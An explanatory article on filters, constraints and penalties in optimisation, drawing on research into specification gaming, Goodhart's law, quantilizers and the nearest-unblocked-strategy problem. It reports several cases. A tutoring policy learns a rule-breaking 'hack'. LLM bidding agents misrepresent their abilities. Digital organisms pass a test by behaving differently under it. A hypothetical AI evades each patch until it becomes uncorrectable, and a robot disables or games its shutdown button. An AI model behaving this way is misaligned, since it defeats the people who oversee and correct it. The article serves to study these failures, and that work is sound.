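# Filtering an optimiser's results or building safety into its objective

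## Where a safety requirement can sit in an optimisation

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. Route planners and chess engines are optimisers, and so is the training process that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well. The objective is the function that scores each option. For a route planner, it might count the hours saved or the parcels delivered on time.

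Most optimisers in practical use must also meet some requirement that the score leaves out. A lorry's route must not cross a bridge that cannot carry it, and a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent. Designers can apply such a requirement to the results after the search or build it into the search. Some people in AI safety argue that checking afterwards fails, because an optimiser with the wrong objective will keep producing unacceptable results and the check will eventually miss one. Engineers who put a separate safety filter between a robot's controller and its motors have reason to disagree.

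### Constraints, penalties and filters

A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be eligible, whatever its score. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on how deep learning handles such conditions, uses the standard form: minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε. Here x is an option, f(x) is its cost (a score with the sign flipped), g(x) measures whatever the requirement limits, and ε is the limit. An option that meets the limit is called feasible.

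A penalty makes an option's score worse for breaking a requirement. In the version that Ramirez and colleagues criticise, the optimiser minimises f(x) + c·g(x), with c fixed beforehand. This formula omits the limit ε, so the designer sets only c, the weight of g relative to f, and the system settles at whatever level of g results. (Methods that use Lagrange multipliers put the limit back and adjust the weight during training.) In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, a language model that should give no unsafe responses gives a few because doing so makes it slightly more helpful. If g is 1 for an unsafe option and 0 for a safe one, every unsafe option receives the same penalty, c.

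A post-hoc filter checks what the optimiser has already chosen. If the choice fails the check, the filter blocks or replaces it.

Everyday language often doesn't distinguish constraints from filters. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists a few things the models should never do, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon. It describes these prohibitions as acting like "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". By the definitions above they are constraints, since neither a customer's instructions nor a persuasive argument can outweigh them. Refusing to act always complies with every item on the list, although Anthropic considers overcautious refusal a serious problem. The list is openly incomplete, covering flagrant, high-stakes cases and leaving the rest to the model's judgment.

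### Five plans for one lorry

Suppose a routing program has to choose one of five plans for a heavily loaded lorry, and it scores the plans by deliveries made on time.

| Plan | Route | Score | Actually safe? | Written check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over the river bridge, too weak for the load | 100 | No | Fails |
| B | Over the canal bridge, just as weak | 97 | No | Passes |
| C | Round by the ring road | 90 | Yes | Passes |
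| D | Through the villages | 70 | Yes | Passes |
| E | Halt at the depot, where a few customers collect | 20 | Yes | Passes |

Coverage is the share of unsafe plans that the written requirement captures. Here the requirement is a list of weak bridges that mistakenly omits the canal bridge, so it captures one of the two unsafe plans.

With no safety requirement, the program picks plan A. The simplest post-hoc filter halts the program if the winning plan fails the safety check. The program still picks A, the filter blocks it, and the lorry stays at the depot, which is plan E, with a score of 20. E is safe, but the program never looked for C, which is also safe and scores 70 points more.

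A designer frustrated by this might change the rule to "block the winner and search again". After the rule blocks A, the program returns B, which passes and sends the lorry onto the canal bridge. The list of bridges hasn't changed, but searching again has replaced an expensive, safe result with an unsafe one.

A constraint with full coverage removes both A and B before the program compares any scores, so C wins. A large enough penalty on every unsafe plan also makes C win. With a penalty of 8 points, A still leads with 92 against C's 90. At 10 points A and C tie, and any larger penalty, however large, makes C win.

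If the constraint uses the flawed list, it excludes A but not B, so the program picks B. A penalty based on the same list has the same result, because it takes a thousand points off A and leaves B at 97.

| Procedure | Flawed list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Block the winner, then halt | E | E |
| Block the winner, search again | B | C |
| Constraint | B | C |
| Penalty above 10 | B | C |

### Position and coverage

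Arguments about filtering easily confuse where a safety requirement sits with how good its coverage is. In the bottom three rows of the table, the requirement sits in three different places and the result is the same each time. Only the quality of the list changes the result. Anyone who compares a filter that has gaps with a constraint that has none will wrongly attribute the difference in results to the constraint's position instead of its coverage.

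The top row differs because its fallback rule ends the search once a plan is blocked. That rule does not protect against poor coverage either. Suppose the river bridge closes for repairs, removing A from the options. B is now the winner, and the flawed list does not rule it out, so the filter never triggers.

A repeated filter and a constraint that use the same check will pick the same plan whatever the scores are, ties aside. The filter goes down the plans from the highest score, rejecting each one that fails the check, until one passes. Every plan above that one has failed, so no plan that passes the check scores higher, and the constraint would pick it too. This holds even if the check is a poor one, which is why the two procedures also agree on B when the list is flawed.

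Route-planning software relies on the fact that a filter, applied often enough, solves a constrained problem. *Multi-Constraint Shortest Path using Forest Hop Labeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies how to find the shortest route whose other costs, such as tolls, stay within set limits. One established exact method generates routes from shortest to longest and tests them one at a time until a route meets the limits.

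The argument depends heavily on "often enough". It assumes that the program can work through the whole ranking, that each plan is finished and can only be accepted or rejected, and that rejecting a plan does not change the optimiser.

### When position changes the answer

The ranking can be too long to finish. Liu and colleagues tested methods of this kind on three American road networks, including New York's, which has 264,246 junctions. When the limit was very tight, the methods could discard most routes early, and when it was very loose, an early route met it. In between, they had to examine tens of thousands of routes to find an answer. In tests with several limits at once, the researchers stopped one such method after 10,000 routes, and some queries went unanswered. Their own method computes the useful trade-offs between length and cost in advance and applies the limits while it assembles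 a route. It ran orders of magnitude faster.

Database designers face the same problem when a program must find the items most similar to a query among those that satisfy some condition. *RACORN* (2026) sorts systems by whether they test the condition before, during or after the search. Systems that test it afterwards must search more widely as qualifying items get rarer. When fewer than about half a percent of items qualify and the program already has a list of them, searching only that list works best. Filtering afterwards also makes it hard to guess how many results to fetch, and according to *Compass* (2025) systems that do so often repeat the search with larger and larger batches.

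A program that does not repeat the search can miss items that qualify. Delmas (2026) notes in *flexvec* that filtering afterwards can cause this when few items pass the filter, because the search spends its effort on candidates that the filter then rejects. The same can happen with the lorry. If the program draws up only its two best plans, even a complete filter rejects both, and the lorry stays at the depot because the program never finds C. These results concern search effort and missed options, in settings where the test is exact and takes little computation. They give no reason to think that a late filter lets more unsafe things through.

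The steps of a plan also depend on one another. *On Constrained and k Shortest Paths* (Bendahi and Fradin, 2024) gives a small example of a network in which a route from s to s′ may accumulate a delay of at most 5. The lowest-cost permitted route goes from s through u and v to s′, with a cost of 4 and a delay of 3. But the lowest-cost permitted route from s to v alone is a direct road with a cost of 1, compared with 3 for going through u. The direct road is so slow that adding the last leg to s′ would exceed the delay limit.

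If a planner takes the road to v that scores better on its objective and is checked only on the last leg, it has therefore already made its mistake by the time it is checked. Each road was permissible when the planner took it. A filter on single steps has to look ahead and check whether each step leaves an acceptable way to continue.

### When the optimiser learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with linked choices of this sort. At each moment the agent, the system that acts, is in some state. The lorry's state is its position, its fuel and the time of day. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new state. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy through trial and error to increase the total reward.

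That total usually gives later rewards less weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines it as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, and a large one gives future rewards more importance (see the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). A penalty of 100 ten steps from now counts for about 90 today if γ is 0.99, and about 35 if γ is 0.9. A harm that arrives late may therefore barely lower the score of the action that caused it.

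A learner can change in response to a filter, but not if the filter is added after training. *MC-CPO* (2026) shows this in simulated tutoring software that earns reward for keeping students engaged. One available action, which the paper labels "hack", collects that reward while breaking the teaching requirements. Trained without constraints, the policy came to choose the hack almost every time and earned a reward of 0.999. A filter that acted only at evaluation left training unchanged, so the underlying policy learned the same behaviour. Training under a constraint drove use of the hack towards zero, and the reward settled at 0.600, as theory predicts for the safe policy in that environment. The reward fell because 0.999 was only available by breaking the rules, not because the constraint was applied during training. The drawback of the late filter is that the underlying policy still proposes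 the forbidden action nearly every time, so any gap in the filter's coverage matters a great deal.

The alternative is to keep the filter active while the system learns, so that the system adapts to it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes passing every action through the filter during training, which keeps the training itself safe. The agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, but this does no harm if the filter is never removed. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, cite control studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept attempting unsafe actions, the filter kept overriding them, and the system oscillated, though they argue that this is avoidable.

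Inside the loop, the filter can still go in more than one place. Markgraf and colleagues examine a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A designer can treat this filter as part of the environment, so that the agent can propose any action and the environment responds to the filtered one, or make it the last stage of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable total reward is the same either way, which matches the lorry result but in a setting with many steps.

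That optimum can be hard to reach, because many different unsafe actions have the same nearest safe action and so earn the same reward. The reward doesn't distinguish an almost acceptable action from a wildly dangerous one. In the experiments, this loss of information did more damage when the filter was inside the policy than when it was in the environment. An extra penalty that grows with the size of the correction helps, and with such remedies the filter inside the policy could match or beat the one in the environment. So a working system may well use both a filter and a penalty.

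The effect of a filter also depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that some common algorithms learn the same policy they would have learned without a filter, while others learn to avoid interventions that reduce their reward.

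## Why the highest-scoring option is often a forbidden one

The two unsafe plans in the lorry example have the highest scores, and there is a general reason to expect this. The score counts the time saved by crossing a weak bridge but leaves out the risk of collapse. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) put this into mathematical form in *An unethical optimization principle*. They argue that an AI that maximises its return will pick unethical strategies more often than their share of the options would suggest, unless its objective takes enough account of what misconduct may eventually cost.

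The paper uses "unethical" in an economic sense, to mean any strategy for which customers, regulators or others might later punish the company, for instance with fines or a boycott. Its example dates from 2018, when a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers charged a fictitious Mohammed Smith noticeably more than a John Smith whose other details were identical. A program that searches a vast number of pricing rules can find one like that because it looks profitable, even if nobody asked for it.

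### Apparent return and hidden cost

Each strategy s has an apparent return A(s), and the program picks the strategy for which A(s) is highest. The hidden cost C(s) is the penalty that may follow if people find out. It is positive for unethical strategies and zero for ethical ones. The true return T(s) is

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s),

where Q(s) takes in every other error in the program's forecast.

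The unethical share η is the proportion of available strategies that are unethical, and p_U is the probability that the program's choice is one of them. Picking at random would make p_U equal to η. To measure how much worse maximising is, Beale and colleagues define the unethical odds ratio, Υ (a capital upsilon):

Υ = [p_U / (1 − p_U)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

If 5% of the available strategies are unethical (η = 0.05), the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 19. If choosing the highest-scoring strategy multiplies those odds by 10 (Υ = 10), they become 10 to 19, so the probability of picking an unethical strategy (p_U) is about 0.35. With η = 0.01 and the same Υ, p_U falls to about 0.09, which is still about nine times the share of strategies that are unethical.

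Υ exceeds 1 because the program ignores the hidden cost, C(s), of unethical strategies. Rearranging the equation for the true return gives A(s) = [T(s) − Q(s)] + C(s). Suppose the bracketed part has the same distribution among ethical and unethical strategies. An ethical strategy's apparent return is just that part, but an unethical one's also includes a positive C(s), so unethical strategies look better on average, by an amount Δ. The hidden cost also varies between unethical strategies, which normally spreads their apparent returns more widely, making their standard deviation larger by a factor of 1 + γ.

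That is a strong assumption, because it means misconduct does as well as honest business after fines, and plenty of misconduct does worse. For example, an insurer that insults its customers loses them straight away. If the options include many such strategies, Δ could be negative.

A wider spread can make up for a lower average. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, also called Gaussian), and unethical strategies return half a standard deviation less on average but are 20% more spread out. An individual unethical strategy is then more likely than an ethical one to exceed any score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the ethical average. The best of 10,000 options typically scores nearly 4 standard deviations above that average, which is well within the range where unethical strategies have the advantage.

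### What happens as the search grows

A bigger search finds higher scores, so its best result depends on which strategies are common among very high scores. With normal returns, Δ of half a standard deviation and γ = 0, an unethical strategy is about 2.4 times as likely as an ethical one to score around 2 standard deviations above the ethical average. It is 6.5 times as likely at 4 standard deviations and about 18 times as likely at 6. The ratio grows without limit, so however small η is, a large enough search reaches scores at which nearly every strategy is unethical, and p_U tends to 1. The same happens if γ is positive and Δ is zero. For exponential and log-normal returns, which have somewhat more extreme values than normal returns, a positive γ is also enough to push p_U to 1.

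If returns instead follow a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, the chance that a return exceeds x is x^−ν, so a lower ν makes extreme values more common. Multiplying the returns by 1 + γ multiplies the chance of exceeding any high score by the same factor, (1 + γ)^ν, while adding a fixed bonus of Δ makes no difference at high enough scores. Υ therefore settles at (1 + γ)^ν. With ν = 7, Υ is about 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. If 5% of the options are unethical, p_U is about 7% in the first case and 47% in the second.

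Real searches are finite. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, the preprint of the same paper, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, a tenth of them unethical, and counted how many of the 200 highest-scoring strategies were unethical. They compared normal returns with moderately fat-tailed ones (a Student t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom).

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal: winner unethical | Normal: top 200 unethical | Fat-tailed: winner unethical | Fat-tailed: top 200 unethical |
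|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 25.7% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| γ = 0.2 | 54.0% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| Both | 86.8% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 32.1% |

An advantage too small to notice in a handful of strategies is enough to make the winner unethical most of the time.

### What a leaky filter changes

Suppose a filter catches nine in ten unethical strategies and passes every ethical one. Suppose also that its misses are random, so a very profitable unethical strategy is as likely to get through as an unprofitable one. If η was 5% before filtering, about 0.5% of the remaining strategies are unethical.

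With fat-tailed returns, a filter that removes nine in ten unethical strategies helps. It doesn't change the limit of Υ but cuts the odds of an unethical choice tenfold, so with Υ = 10 the probability of one, p_U, falls from 35% to 5%. With normal returns, the filter helps only while the search stays small. The unethical strategies it misses still have a higher average return and a wider spread, so p_U still tends to 1 as the search grows. In the simulation's worst case, where returns are normal and unethical strategies have both advantages, the filter lowers p_U from 87% to about 28%. If the search then grows from 10,000 strategies to ten million with the same filter, p_U rises to about 90%.

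Beale and colleagues suggest that AI systems working in very large strategy spaces may need to reject unethical outcomes during optimisation or learning. Their mathematics supports this advice less than it may seem to. As with the flawed list of bridges, a constraint that misses the same one strategy in ten as the filter leads to the same winner. Including C(s) in the objective does help. A penalty can even place every unethical strategy below an available ethical one, but only if it also applies to the strategies that the filter would have missed.

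Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied the same problem in language models. The system they analyse draws N answers, applies a safety constraint by discarding those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer that passes the check and outscores every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 draws, and at least 99% of the time with 500.

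Wachi and colleagues also prove that a safety model's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. They construct cases in which the safety model and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors, yet drawing enough answers still makes an unsafe choice nearly certain. In their experiments with language models, unsafe choices became more common as more answers were drawn, mostly because an unsafe answer that had passed the check became more likely to outrank every safe one.

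Filters rarely miss forbidden options at random. A ban on particular options leaves their close substitutes available, and these nearest unblocked strategies may score almost as well as the originals. The misses then cluster near the top of the ranking, so assuming they are random gives too optimistic an estimate of the filter's safety. That assumption is too pessimistic if the filter concentrates on high-scoring options.

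Beale and colleagues recommend checks of that second kind. They advise risk managers to rank a large sample of strategies by apparent return and have people examine the top few. In the simulation's worst case, examining the top 200 of 10,000 would turn up about 77 unethical strategies, compared with about 20 in a random 200. Risk managers can also use the findings to estimate η roughly. If 35% of the top strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, η is about 5%. The inspectors also learn what kind of misconduct the search tends to find, so the designers can change the search.

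So the paper that sets out the principle also argues for checking an optimiser's results afterwards. Careful inspectors who work down the ranking will reach the best ethical strategy, as the repeated filter did with the complete list of bridges, but in a larger search a great many unethical strategies may rank above it.

### Does misconduct pay, and are the options independent?

The principle requires only that misconduct look profitable to the optimiser, whether or not it is. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had language models act as investors who choose internet memes to post. For most events in the simulation, a harmful meme earned the most if the agent posted it to a sympathetic community, though the platform might remove it. The agents did not know the payoffs. When told they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, all ten models chose harmful memes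 more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. Yet in tournaments the ethical agents finished higher overall. In Beale and colleagues' notation, the models estimated a high A(s) for the harmful memes, but the T(s) was disappointing.

In other cases, misconduct actually improves results, at least until someone notices. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

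The limits also assume that the returns of different strategies are independent, which is false for most real searches. A £500 premium and a £501 premium will bring in nearly the same money. Ten thousand such options may include only a few hundred that differ meaningfully, so the effective search is smaller than it looks. In their preprint, Beale and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number of options from how closely the extreme returns of neighbouring strategies are related. This correlation slows the approach to the limit, but a search that keeps adding meaningfully different strategies still reaches it.

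Correlation can also make the problem worse. According to the preprint's appendix, someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable and unethical. If that is right, every ethical strategy has an unethical neighbour with a higher score, so the top-scoring strategy is unethical even in a small search. For example, the insurer could take its best honest pricing rule and add a small surcharge on certain surnames.

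The comparatively mild result for fat tails depends on ethical and unethical returns having the same kind of tail. If the unethical returns have the fatter tail, p_U tends to 1. If the ethical ones do, p_U tends to zero, and a large search helps. Returns with an upper limit are no safer than normally distributed ones, because if misconduct raises the limit, only unethical options can reach the highest returns. Beale and colleagues advise owners and regulators to sample the returns to see what shape their tails have, but warn against trusting the precise estimates.

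### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law

Hidden penalties are one example of a wider problem with picking the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who does this should expect the chosen option to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high as well as options that are good. If several options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of three estimates will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of thirty about 2.

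In Beale and colleagues' model, Q(s) alone is enough to produce this curse. The hidden cost always inflates the estimates of unethical strategies, and only those, so it changes which kind of strategy wins as well as disappointing the owner. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy starts from a prior view of how good such options usually are and pulls each estimate towards it. This corrects the forecast, but if all the estimates are equally uncertain and share the same prior, they move towards it by the same proportion and stay in the same order, so the unethical strategy still ranks first. The choice can change only if the prior treats suspicious strategies differently, which again requires someone to recognise them.

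A good predictive model is not a complete defence. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the fitted model predicts a gain from the chosen policy but the policy brings none. Estimated constraints can cause a related problem. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) chose among plans for medical treatment or machine maintenance under a budget. Some plans whose average cost was within the budget had more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. A rule that relied on point estimates overran the budget, while one that limited the probability of an overrun stayed within it but gave somewhat worse results.

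Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that fat tails make the effect worse.

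This doesn't contradict Beale and colleagues' finding that fat tails are milder, because the two results concern different tails. In Beale and colleagues' model, the returns of ethical and unethical strategies both have fat tails, so an extremely high score often belongs to an excellent ethical strategy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the tail of the error. If errors reach extremes more often than real merit does, an extreme score is probably the result of an error.

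The effect of optimising a measure also depends on whether its errors are large where the true value is low. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. In one of its examples, large errors coincide with poor results, and optimising the measure drives the true goal towards zero while the error grows without limit.

### Optimising less

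If choosing the highest-scoring option causes the trouble, a designer can build a system that doesn't always choose it. Jessica Taylor proposed one such system, called a quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

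Restricting the base distribution to its top-scoring fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If unethical actions make up a share η of the base distribution, the probability p_U of choosing one is therefore at most η/q. This bound holds for any tail, any Δ and γ, and any number of options.

Suppose lorry drivers cross a forbidden bridge on one trip in a thousand. A routing program that picks at random from the best tenth of drivers' routes will choose such a crossing at most one time in a hundred. If it picks from the best hundredth, the limit rises to one in ten, and if it picks from the best thousandth, there is no guarantee. Filtering out nine in ten forbidden routes before the draw lowers each of these limits about tenfold. A larger set of routes does not weaken that protection, because the program draws from a top fraction instead of always taking the highest-scoring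 route.

Choosing at random from the top options, instead of taking the best one, lowers the average score. With normally distributed scores, the best tenth of options average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the single best of 10,000 averages about 3.85. Choosing from the best hundredth raises the average to about 2.7 but allows ten times as much risk as choosing from the best tenth. The simulation of 10,000 strategies shows the same trade-off. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 picks at random from the top 200, and in the worst case it picks an unethical strategy 38.6% of the time, against 86.8% for the maximiser. With a tenth of the strategies unethical, η/q is 5. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the formula gives no guarantee here, and the improvement depends on the details of that case.

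*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base distribution only by becoming more dangerous. Running a quantilizer also takes a lot of compute, since finding an action in the top hundredth by sampling takes about a hundred attempts.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its base distribution is, and it weakens over a series of decisions. With q = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become a hundred times as likely as under the base distribution when the system chooses them separately, which matters if the two are harmless alone but dangerous together. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

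Other ways of keeping an optimiser close to normal behaviour can be weaker than a quantilizer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that penalising a policy's KL divergence from a base policy, an average measure of how much the two differ, does not solve the problem of fat-tailed errors in the reward. A small probability of an enormously overrated action barely changes that average, whereas a quantilizer limits the probability of each action separately.

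Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with flawed scores. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned forwards and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the maximiser on what the designer wanted. Compared with an agent that simply imitated human play, a quantilizer did substantially better only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

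## Why banning specific options invites close substitutes

A designer who wants to keep an ordinary maximiser can try banning each bad option as it turns up. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, argues that this will often fail. Suppose a system ranks option X highest, and the designer adds a penalty meant to cover X and everything like it. The system may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that the penalty misses.

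A close substitute X′ tends to score well because it shares most of the features that made the banned option X score well. If X scores 100 and the best acceptable option scores 90, a substitute wins only if it escapes the ban and scores more than 90. Banning X is therefore more likely to work when the best acceptable option scores close to X.

### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to systems that choose options for their consequences, or that run some other search in which whatever favoured the banned option can also favour a similar one. It doesn't apply to a vending machine that follows a fixed list of instructions, because if its maker deletes one instruction, the machine doesn't search for another way to get the same result.

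The options must also be too many and too varied for the designer to be sure of having described every relevant neighbour of X. The argument fails for noughts and crosses because the designer can check every square. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two, so a designer who bans the centre can confirm that no other square is an equal substitute. A banned corner does have substitutes, since the other three corners are exactly as good, but the designer can see this too and ban all four at once.

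Finally, the designer must lack an exact definition of a good outcome. Chess has too many positions to list, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. Yudkowsky notes that a very weak program could still have the problem. If it kept moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board for some bad reason, banning that move might well lead it to move the queen to the left-hand edge instead.

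Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that sensible developers would never build a system that maximises X and uses an improvised penalty to exclude some bad solutions, because the design is obviously doomed. He argued that if people can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined goal at all. Yudkowsky answered that he expected advanced systems to end up maximising over a rich set of options anyway, even "approval agents", which choose actions by how highly a person would rate them. Both think patching a wrong objective is a bad plan, but they disagree about whether advanced systems will be the kind that people are tempted to patch.

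### Patching a happiness maximiser

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers add computing power, the AI's range of options grows, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin.

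As the AI becomes more capable, it switches to cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the official list of prohibited substances, and the AI starts work on a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so the AI plans a separate machine to administer heroin, and when they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay people to do it. They then penalise involuntary drugging by anyone, and the AI prepares an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When they penalise persuasion, it goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will. It then identifies a new option of altering people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and looking after their twitching bodies.

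Every patch in the story works on the options it describes. Larger penalties would change nothing, because the AI never incurs them. The problems come from new options that the AI finds after the programmers have written the patch. A period without problems therefore tests the patches only against the options the AI could think of at the time.

Because Yudkowsky designed this thought experiment so that there is always another loophole, it can't show how often real patches fail. The patches are all penalties in the objective, and they keep failing. But someone catches each bad plan before the AI carries it out, either because the programmers can see what the AI is planning or because it has to check its plans with its users. This post-hoc filter works until the AI is too capable for anyone to correct. Yudkowsky accepts that the story might end less badly if the AI kept checking new plans honestly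 and accepting changes to its objective, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

### Loopholes in laws and games

Firms, like optimisers, often respond to a ban with a close substitute when they expect no punishment for obeying the letter of the law but not its spirit. If a city bans lorries over 7.5 tonnes from its centre, a haulier may send two 7-tonne lorries instead of a heavier one. Yudkowsky admits that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but takes such cases as evidence that the pattern occurs in practice.

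The legal comparison also suggests limits to the argument. The lorry ban still does some good, because a few hauliers will find the ring road cheaper than running two lorries. Legislators can also write a general rule against avoidance, which lets a court ask what an arrangement is for. Such a rule can cover schemes nobody foresaw if the judge understands the law's purpose.

In the early 1980s, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, found a loophole in the rules of a naval wargame. Each fleet had to keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swaps, but Lenat found that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it didn't reduce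 the fleet's agility.

### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from researchers who evolve computer programs or simulated creatures. The researchers start with a population, copy its members with random changes and let the more successful ones leave more copies. This process is a search, but it involves no planning.

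In one experiment, the researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the objective instead of adding a filter, and the new score measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores almost tenfold without any jumping.

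Charles Ofria used a filter in an experiment on how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to remove this advantage so he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

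The organisms' copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to reproduce.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could still copy itself faster. Such a test has only about a one in a thousand chance of catching ten of these mutants in a row.

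The filter that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. It succeeded because it measured what Ofria cared about as it happened, whereas the earlier versions inferred it from a brief test that the organisms could pass by behaving differently during it. Every version of the filter ran while the organisms were evolving, so each one shaped what evolved next. Developers create a similar pressure when they train a model against a detector, a classifier that flags bad outputs such as lies.

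Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection is weak evidence of how often patches fail, and it includes some that worked. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, once "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the test did not count as out of order. When researchers limited how much processor time a repair could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In each case, the researchers eventually closed the loopholes by changing the score or banning certain behaviour, and got working repairs.

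A team of physicists used an optimiser to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their model left out constraints that any physicist would take for granted, and the patch added only one of them.

### Directing, limiting and opposing an AI

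Yudkowsky concludes that designers shouldn't compete with the system's search. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that the design of an advanced AI should never bring it into conflict with its human operators. If an AI searches for ways to reach the internet and its designers rely on blocking them, safety depends on the search finding no route they missed. The designers then have to think of every route the AI might find, and they can't be confident that they have.

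In Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways of preventing harm. Directing an AI means giving it the right aims in some domain, so that its designers don't mind if its searches there succeed. Limiting it means keeping it from thinking or acting in domains where its aims may be wrong. Opposing it means trying to stop it from doing something harmful that it would do if it could.

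If designers have successfully directed an AI, it would use an internet connection well. If they have limited it, it would do nothing with a connection it suddenly gained, because they haven't approved that domain. Designers who try to oppose an AI might instead disconnect its computers and put them in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky would still take such precautions, but only as a fallback. He compares them to the concrete shell that engineers build around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down.

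Penalising one way of avoiding shutdown can lead a robot to choose another. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching coffee and nothing if its operators switch it off on the way. If there is a one-in-five chance that they will press the shutdown button, leaving the button alone is worth 8 points on average, while disabling it is worth 10. A 5-point penalty for disabling the button reduces the value of that option to 5, so the robot does better by leaving the button alone. But if the operators would press the button only on seeing some spilt milk, the robot can hide the spill and expect 10 points again.

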